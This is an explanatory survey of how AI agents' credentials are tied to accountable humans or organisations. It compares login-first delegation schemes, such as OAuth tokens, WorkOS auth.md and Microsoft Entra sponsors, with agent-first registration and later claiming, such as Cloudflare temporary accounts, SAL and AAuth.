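# Binding AI agents to accountable people: provisioning by the principal or registration by the agent

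## What binding an AI agent to a person means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling online services or spending money, with little or no step-by-step human direction. For most of these actions it needs a credential, which is a key, token or signed statement that shows who it is or what it may do. A binding is a recorded, checkable link between that credential and a human or organisation, so that someone can be held responsible if the agent causes harm. To create this link, a person can either set up the agent's credential before the agent acts or take ownership after the agent has obtained a credential for itself.

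Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites, lets an agent put a small site online either after or before its user logs in, using the same command-line tool. In the first case, the user logs in to a Cloudflare account through a browser, and the agent then publishes the site under that account. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque describe the second case in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*. The agent tries to publish without a login, gets a message about a temporary option, and runs the command again with that option switched on. Cloudflare then creates an account and gives the tool a token and a web link. The site goes live at once. The agent passes the link to its user, who has 60 minutes to sign in and take over the account. If no one does, Cloudflare deletes the account and the site.

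A visitor to the site would see the same page in both cases, but Cloudflare's records during that first hour would differ. In one case they would show an account holder, and in the other a token and a link but no person. The link doesn't identify the right person either, because anyone who has it can take ownership, as Cloudflare's guide for developers, *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, warns.

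### The terms

Binding is principal-initiated when the user logs in first and agent-initiated when the agent opens the account. The claim is when a person takes over that account, and until then the agent is called an unclaimed agent.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, though definitions vary. Sharif, in an Internet-Draft (a working proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet), defines a principal as a human, an organisation or a service. *Who Sent This Agent?*, adapted from a talk by the founder of the identity-technology company SpruceID, limits the term to a natural person or a legal entity with identifiable ultimate owners. The narrower definition is more useful for accountability because a service cannot pay damages, and somebody would still have to find out who runs it.

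Even in the narrow sense, the principal may not be the accountable person, meaning the human or legal entity that others can identify, reach and hold responsible for what the agent does. In an example from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an employee uses an agent at work, and the managers who review the agent's actions and the corporation could bear some of the responsibility.

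The word "agent" has an older legal meaning, which causes some confusion. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an agent in law as a person with authority to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. The principal may have granted that authority, or may have led the third party to rely on it by words or conduct. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents are not legal entities. Calling software an agent therefore does not by itself produce these legal effects.

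Chan and colleagues divide binding into two operations, authenticating an identity and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. In principal-initiated binding, both can be complete before the agent does anything, whereas in agent-initiated binding the agent is already working and both must wait until a person claims it, which may never happen. Neither operation requires making the person's identity public. Authorities can trace a driver from a car's number plate but passers-by cannot, and a trusted intermediary could hold the identity behind an agent in much the same way. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns a national identity layer for agents in China, describes a person-first scheme that keeps the two operations separate. A person proves their identity once, then links each agent individually by registering its public key (the half of a cryptographic key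 pair that others use to check the agent's signatures).

### Five tests of accountability

A service that receives a request from an agent can ask who the agent is (authentication), what it may do (authorisation) and who answers for it (accountability). Answering the first two questions does not answer the third. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers an agent that exceeds its user's budget when booking a trip. The booking site may know exactly which software made the request and hold a valid permission to charge the card, but it is still unclear who should bear the extra cost. Authentication and authorisation are also distinct. Identifying the software gives a service very little basis for deciding whether to allow the request, and a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

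Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources and judged authentication the most mature of the functions they examined. They found that existing standards handle only simple cases of delegation, the passing of limited authority from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. The governance documents they read mostly diagnose problems and give little guidance on fixing them.

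Accountability is the vaguest of the three ideas. It is easier to check when split into five tests, and a binding can pass some and fail others.

1. Can someone identify the person? The record has to lead to a human or a legal entity. Chan and colleagues observe that some services can trace an action only to a pseudonymous internet user.
2. Can someone reach that person? A correct name with a dead email address, or the name of a dissolved company, gives an injured party nobody to complain to.
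3. Can someone attribute the act to this agent? Many users may be running the same model at once, so the record has to pick out the instance, meaning the particular running copy with its own user, history and tools. Network addresses do this badly, because they can change and several users can share one.
4. Can someone stop the agent? Revoking a credential ends the agent's access wherever that credential worked. The agent itself may keep running, and it may hold other credentials.
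5. Can the injured party get redress? This might mean undoing the act or paying for the damage.

Redress usually depends on the first two tests. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) write that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. But knowing the accountable person's name is not enough. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends that a service check who sent an agent and what the person allowed, apply its own limits, and issue a receipt. With the receipt, the person can see, stop and challenge what the agent did in their name. This mainly helps the agent's own user. A stranger harmed by the agent also needs a way to reach the accountable person.

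Suppose the website from the opening example is a fake shop that collects card numbers, and a victim complains after 40 minutes. The table compares two ways the agent might have got its access.

| Test | A company logged in first, and five of its agents share one token | The agent opened a temporary account that nobody has claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Yes, if the company gave its real details | No |
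| Reach | Yes, if those details are current | No |
| Attribute | To the company, but not to one of the five agents | To the session that holds this one account |
| Stop | Only by cutting off all five agents | The site, yes; the agent may try to open another account |
| Redress | The victim has a company to pursue | Nothing through the account |

The unclaimed account does better on attribution but fails on nearly everything the victim cares about. Claiming the account would not necessarily fix that. If the claimant signs up with a throwaway email address, the account has a recorded owner, but the victim still doesn't know who that person is.

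Shared tokens are also used in practice. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API (application programming interface) keys, the credentials one program uses to call another, and that only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. SpruceID, which has a commercial interest because it sells identity technology, describes the same weakness in agents assembled from several vendors' parts, where the chain of delegation may end at an API key instead of a person.

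### Why the order became a practical question

Sign-up pages are designed for a human with a browser. Chatterjee and colleagues write that an agent that needs a new account runs into a browser login flow, a dashboard to click through, a token to copy and paste, and a multi-factor prompt. A developer sitting beside a coding assistant can handle these steps, though they are annoying. A background agent has nobody to handle them, so they call the sign-up step "a hard stop" for such an agent. They also want to remove the step for a commercial reason, because a stuck agent may deploy somewhere else. Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026) dates the launch of the agent-first route to 19 June 2026.

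Growth in agent traffic adds to the pressure, though it is hard to tell how much. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that, by Cloudflare's count from the month before, more than half of internet traffic was non-human and requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%. The first figure can mislead, because most non-human traffic does not come from agents in the sense used here. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises a study by the security firm HUMAN Security of more than a quadrillion interactions in 2025. Crawlers gathering training data made up 68% of AI-driven traffic, scrapers collecting data for immediate use made up 32%, and agents carrying out tasks as a person using a browser would made up about 1.7%.

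That small share has grown very fast. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose 7,851% in a year, according to HUMAN Security's figure cited in Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026). But HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) records a 14.8% rise in June 2026 and then a decline in July. Nobody has a full count. Cloudflare says bots overtook humans in June 2026, with 57.5% of webpage requests, while the French security group Thales says they did so in 2023. Even Cloudflare has to extrapolate, because only a little over 20% of the web is behind its network (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*). Agents that browse the way people do often evade detection, so the counts probably miss some of the agents that matter most for accountability.

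Osmonbekov reports a figure from the payments company Stripe that agents now send 70% of the commands used to access data through its API. This matters for binding because such commands normally carry a credential that belongs to someone's account. The same article quotes Rudy Yang, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, who thinks agents cannot yet take a full part in the online economy because nobody has solved payments and liability.

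*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that the order matters because agents act semi-autonomously, cost little to create, and work across organisational boundaries. Each of these traits makes it harder to say who is responsible, and would do so even if agents were a small part of the traffic.

### Responsible agents or responsible principals

Binding an agent to a person assumes that someone other than the agent should answer for it. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two models. In the Autonomous Responsibility Model, agents bear liability themselves, which implies legal personhood. In the Binding Agent Model, an agent is an accountable tool tied to a specific human or organisational principal. The paper argues that only the Binding Agent Model is workable under current technology and law, because AI has no status as a legal subject and agency law attributes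 an agent's actions to its principal.

The first ground holds for now, but legislators could change that, and Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is already considering a bill on legal personhood for agents. The second is weaker than it looks. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes agency law as concerning authority that one person holds on behalf of another, so applying it to software would mean extending it. Even when the agent is human, principals try to escape liability by arguing that the relationship never existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. A binding is useful evidence that the relationship existed, but much weaker evidence that the agent stayed within its authority, unless the record also shows what the principal allowed.

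Lin and colleagues do ask for such a record. They reason that for ordinary software, it is enough that a device lets only its owner in. But an agent makes its own decisions and deals with outsiders, who need proof they can check for themselves that the user authorised each critical action. In their example, a buyer's agent orders a laptop from a merchant's agent. If the buyer's agent merely signs the order with a key, the merchant learns only that the sender has the key. A thief with the same key could run different code, sign the output, and pass the same check.

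Their proposed system therefore starts with the person. The user proves a real identity and registers the agent, and the agent later supplies cryptographic proof that it is running the registered code for that user. This is a strict form of principal-initiated binding. The Binding Agent Model does not require that order, since a claimed agent also has a principal on record. But it does not allow for an unclaimed agent, which cannot bear responsibility itself and has no principal that a stranger could find. Somebody usually did start the agent, but while it is unclaimed, no checkable record leads to that person. This can last up to an hour with Cloudflare, and longer with services that set a later deadline or none.

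## How people and organisations provision agents before they act

Principal-initiated binding records a name before the agent gets a credential. The name may come from a user who logs in and delegates, from an agent provider (the company that runs the agent) that vouches for its user, or from an employer that enters the agent in a company directory.

### Delegation by a user

Software already acts for people on the web through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without learning the password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an online calendar that needs a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The calendar sends the traveller to the airline's own login page, where the traveller logs in, sees which permissions the calendar needs, and approves them. The airline then issues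 an access token, a string that works only for the approved purposes (its scopes) and usually only for a limited time. The calendar can keep reading the itinerary after the traveller goes offline.

An AI agent can take the calendar's place with little change. The user logs in and consents, the service issues a token, and the service's logs can then show the user's account, the application that used it, and the scopes. But OAuth identifies the application, not the agent, so if a user runs three agents through the same application, an investigator may be unable to tell which one acted.

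South and colleagues would add credentials for the agent itself. They build on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind "log in with Google" buttons, in which a company such as Google acts as an OpenID Provider and confirms who the user is. The user logs in to the OpenID Provider, registers the agent there, and then signs a statement authorising it. An AI vendor could handle the registration in the background when the user creates an assistant. This produces three tokens:

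- The user's ID token, signed by the OpenID Provider, describes the person. Everyday logins use the same token.
- The agent-ID token contains information about the agent. This may be just a unique identifier, or it may include the agent's abilities, its limitations and its links to other AI systems.
- The delegation token, signed by the user, refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the agent may do. It also needs an expiry time or an address where services can check for revocation, and it can include a summary of the agent's goal.

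The delegation token matters most for accountability. It ties one user to one agent, and because the user signed it, an investigator can compare what the agent did with what the user allowed. If the agent that exceeded its user's budget when booking a trip had carried a delegation token, the booking site could have read the spending limit before charging the card.

This only works if the limits are precise enough for a computer to check, and people tend to give instructions in ordinary language. As a compromise, South and colleagues suggest using a language model to translate those instructions into a formal access policy, which the user then corrects and approves. For example, a user might write that the agent can read and edit one project's folders but must stay out of the financial ones, and the model would produce a policy that lists the folders. They admit that users may miss mistakes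 in the translation, and that an attacker could manipulate the model into writing a looser policy than the user intended.

Users might also have to sign in again for each service, much as they do when setting up a new email program, and the OpenID Provider could track their agents across services. The link to the person may be weak, too. South and colleagues accept an email account as the user's identity, as most applications do, so even a valid delegation token could be traceable only to an email address.

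The protocols agents commonly use are less precise than this proposal. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, find that the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol standardise only coarse scopes. If a scope lets an agent send email from its user's account, the log would prove that the user allowed the agent to send emails in general, but it would be poor evidence that the user wanted a particular email that caused trouble. Some research systems are more exact. In SUDP, which Zhou and Zhang survey, the user approves a standardised description of one operation. A custodian keeps the credentials away from the agent and carries out only the operation that matches.

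### Vouching by the agent provider

Someone who uses an agent from an AI company usually has an account there, so the company could tell other services whose agent it is running. South and colleagues encourage this, but they consider the current methods too weak. One is to put the user's details in the line of text that a browser or bot sends to identify itself to a website. The website has no good way to verify that line, a problem that a signed statement from the company would solve.

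WorkOS, which sells login software to businesses, has designed a procedure for such statements. It centres on auth.md, a short file in which a service explains how agents can register. In WorkOS's *For apps*, a guide for these services, the "agent verified" flow runs as follows:

1. The agent requests something from the service. The service refuses, and includes in its refusal the address of a page with registration details.
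2. The agent asks the user for consent to share their identity with this particular service.
3. The agent provider signs a statement called an ID-JAG, which is valid only at this service. It contains the provider's web address, a stable code for the user, the time of the user's last login, an expiry time, and a verified email address or phone number.
4. The agent sends the statement to the service, which looks for the provider on its list of trusted providers and checks the signature against the provider's public key. The service also rejects statements that are out of date, meant for another service, or copies of earlier ones. By default, the user must have logged in to the provider within the past hour.
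5. The service matches the user to an account. If it has linked the same provider and user code before, it uses the same account again. If only the email address or phone number matches, the user has to sign in and confirm the link, since a provider could otherwise assert a victim's email address. If nothing matches, the service either creates an account or turns the agent away.
6. The service gives the agent an assertion signed with its own key, and the agent exchanges this for an access token.

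The agent sends the first message here, and the service may open a new account for it. This is still principal-initiated binding, because the user consents and the provider vouches before the service issues any credential.

WorkOS recommends that the service log the provider, the user code, the agent platform and an identifier for the agent's context, so that its staff can match their records to the provider's in a later investigation. The service knows what the agent did there and has a contact address for the user, while the provider may know who pays for the account and what the user told the agent to do. A stranger with a complaint might therefore need both companies to cooperate.

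The service also relies heavily on the provider's honesty and security. WorkOS warns that an attacker who compromises a trusted provider compromises every delegation that passes through it.

The provider can later withdraw its assertion, for example if it discovers that someone has stolen the user's account. To do this, it sends the service a signed message called a Security Event Token, which identifies the user by the same code. The service checks the signature, confirms that the provider is on its trusted list, and cancels all the credentials it has issued for that user through that provider. Because the code identifies the user, if the user runs two agents through the same provider, both lose access. Each message is addressed to one service, so the provider has to notify the others separately.

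The agent or an administrator can also cancel a single access token, through a different address at the service. This does much less, because the service's own assertion stays valid and the agent can exchange it for a fresh token. An investigator who finds a cancelled token in the logs therefore can't conclude that the agent lost access at that point.

### Provisioning by an organisation

Companies keep directories of who may use which systems, and Microsoft has extended its directory, Entra, to cover AI agents. An employee or a program gives each agent its own identity, using a template called a blueprint. Employees who do this through the admin centre need a role such as Agent ID Developer, according to Microsoft's documentation.

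The system separates technical control from responsibility. An owner manages the agent's settings and credentials, while a sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Microsoft requires every blueprint and agent identity to have a sponsor when it is created, but makes owners optional. In its workshop guidance, Microsoft justifies assigning these roles by warning that without sponsors and owners, no human is accountable when an agent accumulates excessive permissions or behaves oddly during a security incident.

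Microsoft lets sponsors stop an agent but not start it again. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a correction on 4 September 2026. The documentation had said that sponsors could enable and disable agent identities. It now says that they can disable or provisionally delete an agent, and refers them to an owner or administrator if they do so by mistake. This split seems sensible, since a sponsor who can shut down an agent without technical help is more useful in an emergency.

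An investigator inside the company can use the agent's identity to find its sponsor, and Microsoft lets directory users view agent identities without an administrator role. A customer harmed by the agent has no such access and depends on the company to look up the sponsor and pass on the complaint.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a record that outsiders could check too. The agent's owner signs a credential that authorises the agent, and a blockchain holds the identifiers and a register of revocations. The formal model has two sets of records, one for ownership and one for delegation. In plain notation, with *u* for the human owner, *a* for the agent and *p* for a permission:

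```
Own contains (u, a)
    if u is the accountable owner of a

Del contains (u, a, p, start, end)
    if u has given a permission p from start to end

Authorized(u, a, p, t) is true exactly when
    (u, a) is in Own, and
    (u, a, p, start, end) is in Del for some start <= t <= end, and
    u has not revoked that delegation by time t
```

Because the two sets are separate, the ownership record remains after a delegation expires and the agent loses its permission. An investigator can therefore still find out whose agent it was. Authority has to come from the owner, because the same *u* must appear in both sets.

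In the paper's example, Alice owns a trading agent and allows it to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. The agent generates its own cryptographic keys, which resembles agent-initiated binding, but the blockchain records Alice's ownership in the same block as the agent's details, so the agent is never registered without an owner. Accountability depends on when the agent is linked to a person, and little on who generated the keys.

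The example also covers a trade that is already under way when Alice loses confidence in the agent. Any trade above $10,000 must wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. Alice revokes the agent's authority five blocks after it submits a $50,000 trade, so the revocation is final 25 blocks after submission and the trade fails. On these figures, she has roughly nine minutes from submission to revoke the agent's authority, and a later revocation might not be final before the trade goes through.

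Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their system provides attribution but not enforcement. It cannot make an owner pay compensation beyond any collateral the owner locked up in advance. Alice's signature proves only that whoever holds a certain key owns the agent, which qualifies their claim that the system can prove who is liable. Because the scheme accepts an email address or a simple self-made identifier for the human, someone else would have to establish who "Alice" is.

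In May 2026, scientists, officials and developers met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. They also set out a principle of traceable identity: each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that specify what it may do, expire after a set time, and cannot be transferred to another agent. Other parties should be able to verify whom they are dealing with, trace actions to an agent afterwards, and intervene when it malfunctions.

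The principle divides this work among several companies. Those that build agents should design them to carry proof of who authorised them and for what, which an unclaimed agent would lack. Those that deploy agents should renew the credentials when the agent or its underlying model changes. Cloud platforms should tie each credential to a trusted computing environment, so that a thief cannot use it elsewhere. When an agent outlives the session in which a user authorised it, organisations also need a policy on whether its old credentials expire, transfer to another person or need fresh approval. These duties mostly concern the agent's identity and do not specify how thoroughly anyone should check the identity of the person who authorised it.

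### Named owners who cannot answer for the agent

Giving every agent a credential in advance doesn't guarantee that somebody will be accountable for what it does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes how investigators can identify the agent at fault but fail to trace it to an accountable principal. Sometimes several people share the account that the agent used, or nobody's name is attached to it. Sometimes one agent serves many people and the logs don't show who asked for what. Sometimes the company's identity system has no proper link between agents and the people responsible for them.

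The plainest case is a shared service account. The company correctly provisions the credential before any agent acts, but as with the fake shop's shared token, nobody can tell from the log which agent did what. If five teams run their agents through the account and one agent deletes a customer's data, each team can say the agent was probably another team's.

When an agent borrows a user's login, the log does name a person, but it may not show that an agent acted. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that services often cannot distinguish agents' actions from their users' own. In the paper's medical example, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that don't specify its limitations, and the portal gives it access to everything the physician could see. This includes a specialist's video assessment,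 which the agent cannot process because it handles only text. The agent bases its diagnosis on the written records and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. An investigator who read the portal's logs might conclude that the physician had reviewed the whole file.

Companies probably often run agents on people's logins. Going by Otsuka and colleagues' figures, about a third of companies neither use shared keys nor treat agents as independent identities. The researchers say these companies run agents on credentials inherited from human users.

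Nominal owners are harder to spot, since the record looks complete. Microsoft's rules for sponsors can easily produce them. If a person creates an agent through an application and specifies no sponsor, that person usually becomes the sponsor automatically. If a program creates the agent by itself, the program must name a sponsor, but the creation rules don't require the sponsor to accept. An agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, and up to five can be groups, in which every member has a sponsor's powers. With that many people responsible, each can reasonably assume that someone else is watching. In a post on its developer blog, Microsoft (2026) limited the kinds of group that can become sponsors but left existing assignments in place.

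Microsoft seems aware of the risk, since it exempts people with agent-administration roles from automatic sponsorship so as not to overburden them. Other employees could face the same burden, especially as some agents now get their identities automatically. Microsoft says that Foundry, its platform for building agents, creates and manages these identities throughout an agent's life. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human one. Most of these may be ordinary software accounts, but if one in ten belonged to an agent, there would be about 14 agents per employee, each needing a sponsor. Even a diligent sponsor may leave the company, and the directory then names someone who can no longer answer for the agent.

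Consent can become a formality in the same way. South expects that as agents multiply, users will face thousands of authorisation requests and start approving them by reflex. The delegation record would still contain a genuine signature, but the user might not know what they had signed.

Reid and colleagues say that failures to trace an agent to its principal are gaps in an organisation's controls, and that mature standards can already close them. In their view, a company should give each agent a lasting identifier and link it to a named owner who oversees the agent's configuration and behaviour. The identifiers must also distinguish between running copies of the same agent. The company should manage agents in the same system as its other accounts, with specified permissions, and should not let them use shared credentials or their principals' credentials.

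The reply is convincing for shared accounts and borrowed logins. A company can stop handing out shared keys this year. Tokens can also have separate fields for the user and the agent, which would have let the telemedicine portal detect that it was dealing with software. Companies that haven't made these changes have mostly held off for convenience.

The reply is weaker for nominal owners. A directory can check that the owner field names a current employee, but no technical standard can check that the employee understands what the agent does or has time to watch it, so managers have to. Reid and colleagues suggest measures for people who review agents' work, such as limiting each reviewer's workload and planting errors among the outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. A company could test its sponsors in the same way, though it would have to accept that some would fail and that it might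 need to run fewer agents.

Reid and colleagues make the reply only about systems in which one organisation governs every agent. They argue that once agents deal with other companies' agents, the available controls depend increasingly on shared agreements and public infrastructure. A well-run company can know who is responsible for each of its own agents and still not know who is responsible for an outside agent that sends it an order.

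Agents that serve several people remain a partial exception even within one company. Reid and colleagues base their confidence in existing standards on South's white paper, but South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents. Logging who requested each task needs no new protocol and would settle many disputes, but not all. For example, if two colleagues with different permissions instruct the same agent in a group chat, it might combine their requests into an action that neither had the authority to order. The log would show who asked for what, but the company would still have to decide which of them should answer for the result.

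## How agents register themselves and are claimed later

Agent-initiated binding resembles an older problem with wireless devices. A new device has no owner, and it must be set up to obey only the person who bought it. Stajano and Anderson worked out rules for this in *The Resurrecting Duckling* (1999), and designers of agent sign-up face several of the same choices.

### Giving a new device an owner

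Someone who buys a television wants it to respond to their remote control and not their neighbour's. If they sell the television, it has to respond to the buyer's remote instead. Stajano and Anderson wanted to arrange this without a central register. The devices they considered often had no connection to a server, and they saw no prospect of an official service for every household gadget, since the UK had stopped licensing dogs because it was uneconomic.

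The device accepts the first entity that sends it a secret key as its owner, much as a duckling treats the first moving, noisy thing it sees as its mother. After that, only the owner can control it, though others can still interact with it, for example by asking a thermometer for a reading. The bond ends only when the device "dies", which wipes the owner's key and makes it ready for a new owner. The designer decides what triggers this. A hospital thermometer can reset when a doctor drops it back into the disinfectant, some devices after a fixed time, and a device that thieves might want only on its owner's command. In case the owner loses the key, the manufacturer can hold a master password that forces a reset.

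A device that obeys the first key it receives is safe only if the right person sends that key. With ten identical thermometers in a bowl, a doctor's handheld computer could easily pair by radio with the wrong one. Stajano and Anderson therefore recommend that the doctor transfer the key by touching the thermometer with an electrical contact, which leaves no doubt about which two devices are involved.

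A service that lets agents register themselves also has to decide who can become an agent's owner and how long to wait for one. Because an agent isn't a physical object, these services use links, codes and signatures to match it with a person.

The comparison fails in two ways. An unclaimed agent may already be working, while a thermometer in the bowl has no work to do until a doctor picks it up. The thermometer also stores its owner's key and rejects commands from anyone else. Claiming an agent usually changes only a record at one service. The agent still follows whoever gives it instructions, and it may have unclaimed accounts at other services.

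### Anonymous start in auth.md

The auth.md procedure, in which an agent provider can vouch for its user, also has a route for agents that no provider vouches for, such as custom scripts. WorkOS's *User claimed* guide offers services two versions of this route. In the version called anonymous start, the agent gets a limited credential at once:

1. The agent sends a registration request that gives its type as "anonymous" and names nobody.
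2. The service checks that it hasn't had too many such requests, creates a numbered registration, and marks it as the work of an agent.
3. The service replies with a signed assertion, which the agent can use to get access, and a claim token, which it will need when a person wants to take over. The reply also lists the agent's permissions before and after a claim. In WorkOS's example, the agent can only read before the claim, and can read and write afterwards.
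4. The agent exchanges the assertion for an access token with the restricted permissions and starts work.
5. When the user wants to take ownership, the agent sends the service the claim token and the user's email address.
6. The service returns a six-digit code and a link, and the agent shows both to the user. The code should last ten minutes at most.
7. The user opens the link and signs in, or signs up. The service checks that this account matches the email address from the agent and turns away anyone else.
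8. The user types in the code, and the service marks the registration as claimed.
9. The agent has meanwhile been asking the service every few seconds whether the claim is complete. It now receives a new access token with the wider permissions, and a new assertion that includes the user's email address.

WorkOS adapted the later steps from a standard for signing in on devices without a convenient keyboard. On a television, for example, the viewer types a code from the screen into a phone. The code serves the same purpose as Stajano and Anderson's electrical contact. It shows that the person on the sign-in page has seen what the agent displayed, but not that this person gave the agent its instructions.

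The email check stops a stranger who intercepts the code from claiming the agent, but it works only if the agent, or whoever controls it, supplies the right address.

WorkOS lets each service decide how long an agent may stay unclaimed, so one service might allow an hour and another a year. The user can claim the agent at any time before its registration expires. The service also decides what kind of owner to record. This could be a user, a workspace, an account or an organisation, not all of which are accountable persons.

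If the service keeps the logs that WorkOS recommends, it records the registration, each token, the claim request and the user who confirmed it, all under the same registration number. An investigator can then connect what the agent did while unclaimed to the person who later claimed it. If nobody claims the agent, the log ends with an expiry notice, and the best lead may be the network address from which the agent registered.

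WorkOS gives conflicting guidance on the agent's old credentials. In its claim instructions, it tells services to cancel the access tokens the agent obtained earlier. But in its security notes, it warns that anyone who copied one of those tokens keeps access after the claim, now with the wider permissions, and presents forced replacement as an option for security-sensitive customers. A careful service would also cancel the old assertion, because anyone who holds it could otherwise exchange it for a new token with the wider permissions.

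### Email first

In the other version, the agent gives the user's email address in its first request. The service returns a claim token, a code and a link, but no assertion, so the agent cannot yet get an access token. The agent receives its first assertion and access token only after the user signs in with that address and types the code. WorkOS recommends this version for services that cannot accept any use by an unclaimed agent.

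Email-first registration uses almost the same messages as an anonymous start, and the agent sends the first message in both. But with email first, a person confirms the agent before it can do anything at the service. This is principal-initiated binding even though the agent began the process, as when a provider vouches for its user. Who starts the process and when the agent gets its power are separate choices, and the timing matters more for accountability. A regulator who wanted to prevent unclaimed agents from acting could still allow agents to start sign-up and prohibit only credentials that work before a person confirms the agent.

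The drawback is that the agent has to wait for its user. If it needs a new service at two in the morning, it can send the request, but the code will expire long before the user wakes up. The agent would have to ask for a new code later and couldn't use the service in the meantime.

Inkbox, another service where agents can sign themselves up, also has the agent name its supposed owner at sign-up. Unlike an anonymous registration, this puts an owner's name on record, but the name is only the agent's claim until that person confirms it. The agent could make a mistake, or its user could tell it to give someone else's name. A service that treated the name as a binding would hold someone responsible who may never have heard of the agent.

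### Temporary accounts at Cloudflare

Cloudflare limits its unclaimed accounts mainly by time. An agent that publishes a site without a login gets a temporary account for 60 minutes. According to Cloudflare, the agent can use this account to run code, store data in several kinds of database, manage task queues and obtain the certificates that browsers use to check a secure connection. This is much more than the read-only access in WorkOS's example.

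Chatterjee and colleagues demonstrate the process by telling a coding agent to build a "hello world" page without asking any questions. The agent writes the code, publishes it, and fetches the page to check that it matches. When they ask for different wording, the agent publishes a new version from the same account, which it can do any number of times before the hour is up. A user who claims the account gets the databases and other resources along with the site.

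Cloudflare deletes the account if no one claims it by the deadline, which in Stajano and Anderson's terms is death of old age. The deadline firmly limits how long an unclaimed site can stay online, whereas auth.md leaves that limit to each service. It does less about harm that happens quickly. A fake shop could collect card numbers for most of an hour, and deleting the account also removes the site as evidence unless someone has kept a copy.

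Cloudflare accepts any claimant who has the link, while a service that follows WorkOS's instructions accepts only the person whose email address the agent supplied. Cloudflare's process is simpler because the agent doesn't need to know its user's email address, but it makes a leaked link more dangerous.

### Two signatures in SAL

With auth.md, an agent replaces its credentials when someone claims it. Emmerich argues against this in *How the SAL claim handshake binds humans to agents without key custody*. In SAL, a protocol Emmerich designed, the agent generates a cryptographic key pair and keeps the private key for as long as the agent exists. Until someone claims it, the agent can take only a restricted set of actions.

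To claim the agent, a person signs a statement that refers to the agent's public key, and the agent signs an acknowledgement. The network checks both signatures and records the link, along with the time and both parties' identifiers. The person never receives the agent's private key.

Emmerich gives two main reasons for this arrangement. A person who held the agent's key could impersonate the agent, so an investigator could not tell which of them had signed a message. And if the agent got a new key when someone claimed it, its earlier actions would belong to a different identity. In SAL the key stays the same, so the agent keeps its history from before the claim. The owner can still suspend the agent or revoke its permissions without using or changing the key.

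Once an agent is claimed in SAL, it can ask for wider permissions, but a service decides on each one. In auth.md, the wider permissions come with the claim. SAL's approach seems safer where a service knows little about the claimant, since the service can record the owner and still refuse to let the agent spend money.

In Emmerich's example, the owner's identifier is derived from a public key, so the record and its two signatures lead to a keyholder, not to a named person. The same is true of the record for Alice's trading agent. The signatures also don't guarantee that the owner and agent are separate, because that depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on its owner's laptop and stores its key in an ordinary file, the owner can copy the file and sign as the agent.

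### AAuth and the person server

AAuth also lets the agent control its own key. Hardt (2026) explains in *AAuth Protocol*, an Internet-Draft from 25 September 2026, that a developer usually knows which services an ordinary program will call and can register it with each of them in advance, but an agent discovers services while it works. In AAuth, the agent therefore signs every request with its own key, and its first request to a service counts as its registration.

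The agent needs an identity before it makes that request. It generates a key pair and passes whatever check its agent provider requires. The provider then issues an agent token, which ties the key to an identifier and should last no more than 24 hours.

A person enters the process through a person server, a service they choose to represent them to everyone else. When the agent first contacts this server, the server authenticates the person and shows them a consent screen with the agent provider's name and logo. If the person approves, the server records the binding. It can then issue person tokens, which show services that the agent acts for a particular person.

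The person server must bind each agent to exactly one person and must refuse anyone else who later tries to claim it. If an employee who owns an agent leaves the company, someone has to revoke the old binding and create a new one. Microsoft's directory is less strict and allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent.

In April 2026, *AAuth Bootstrap* (Hardt, 2026) required the user of a web or mobile app to approve the agent at the person server before the agent could get an identity. The server then issued a short-lived token, which the agent had to present to get its identity. In May, *AAuth Bootstrap Guidance* (Hardt, 2026) dropped this procedure. "Bootstrap" now refers only to how an agent gets an identity from its provider, and Hardt states explicitly that it doesn't bind the agent to a person. That happens later, when the agent first contacts the person server.

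The change also means that people who use an app on several devices have more agents to keep track of. In the April draft, such a person had a single agent identity for the app. The May guidance describes one identity per installation, so someone with the app on a phone, a laptop and a tablet would have three agents to bind.

Hardt writes that every agent has a person who is accountable for it, but AAuth doesn't require an agent to have a person server. A service may accept an agent on the agent's own identity, in which case the service learns who the provider is but not the person. AAuth sets no deadline for binding an agent to a person, so an agent could work unbound indefinitely as long as it used only services that didn't ask for a person token.

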